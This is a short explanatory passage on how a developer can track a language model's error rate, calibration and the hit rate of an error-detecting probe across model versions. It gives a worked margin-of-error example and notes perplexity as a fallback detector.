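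A developer can check each new version of the model by having it answer a fixed set of questions. People or a judge model label the answers, and the developer recalculates the error rate, the calibration and the shares of right and wrong answers that the detector flags. If the detector flags 70% of 300 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the developer would notice a drop to 55% but could miss a drop to 67%. If the probe fails, the app can use perplexity, which needs only a new threshold, until the developer has enough labelled answers to retrain the probe.
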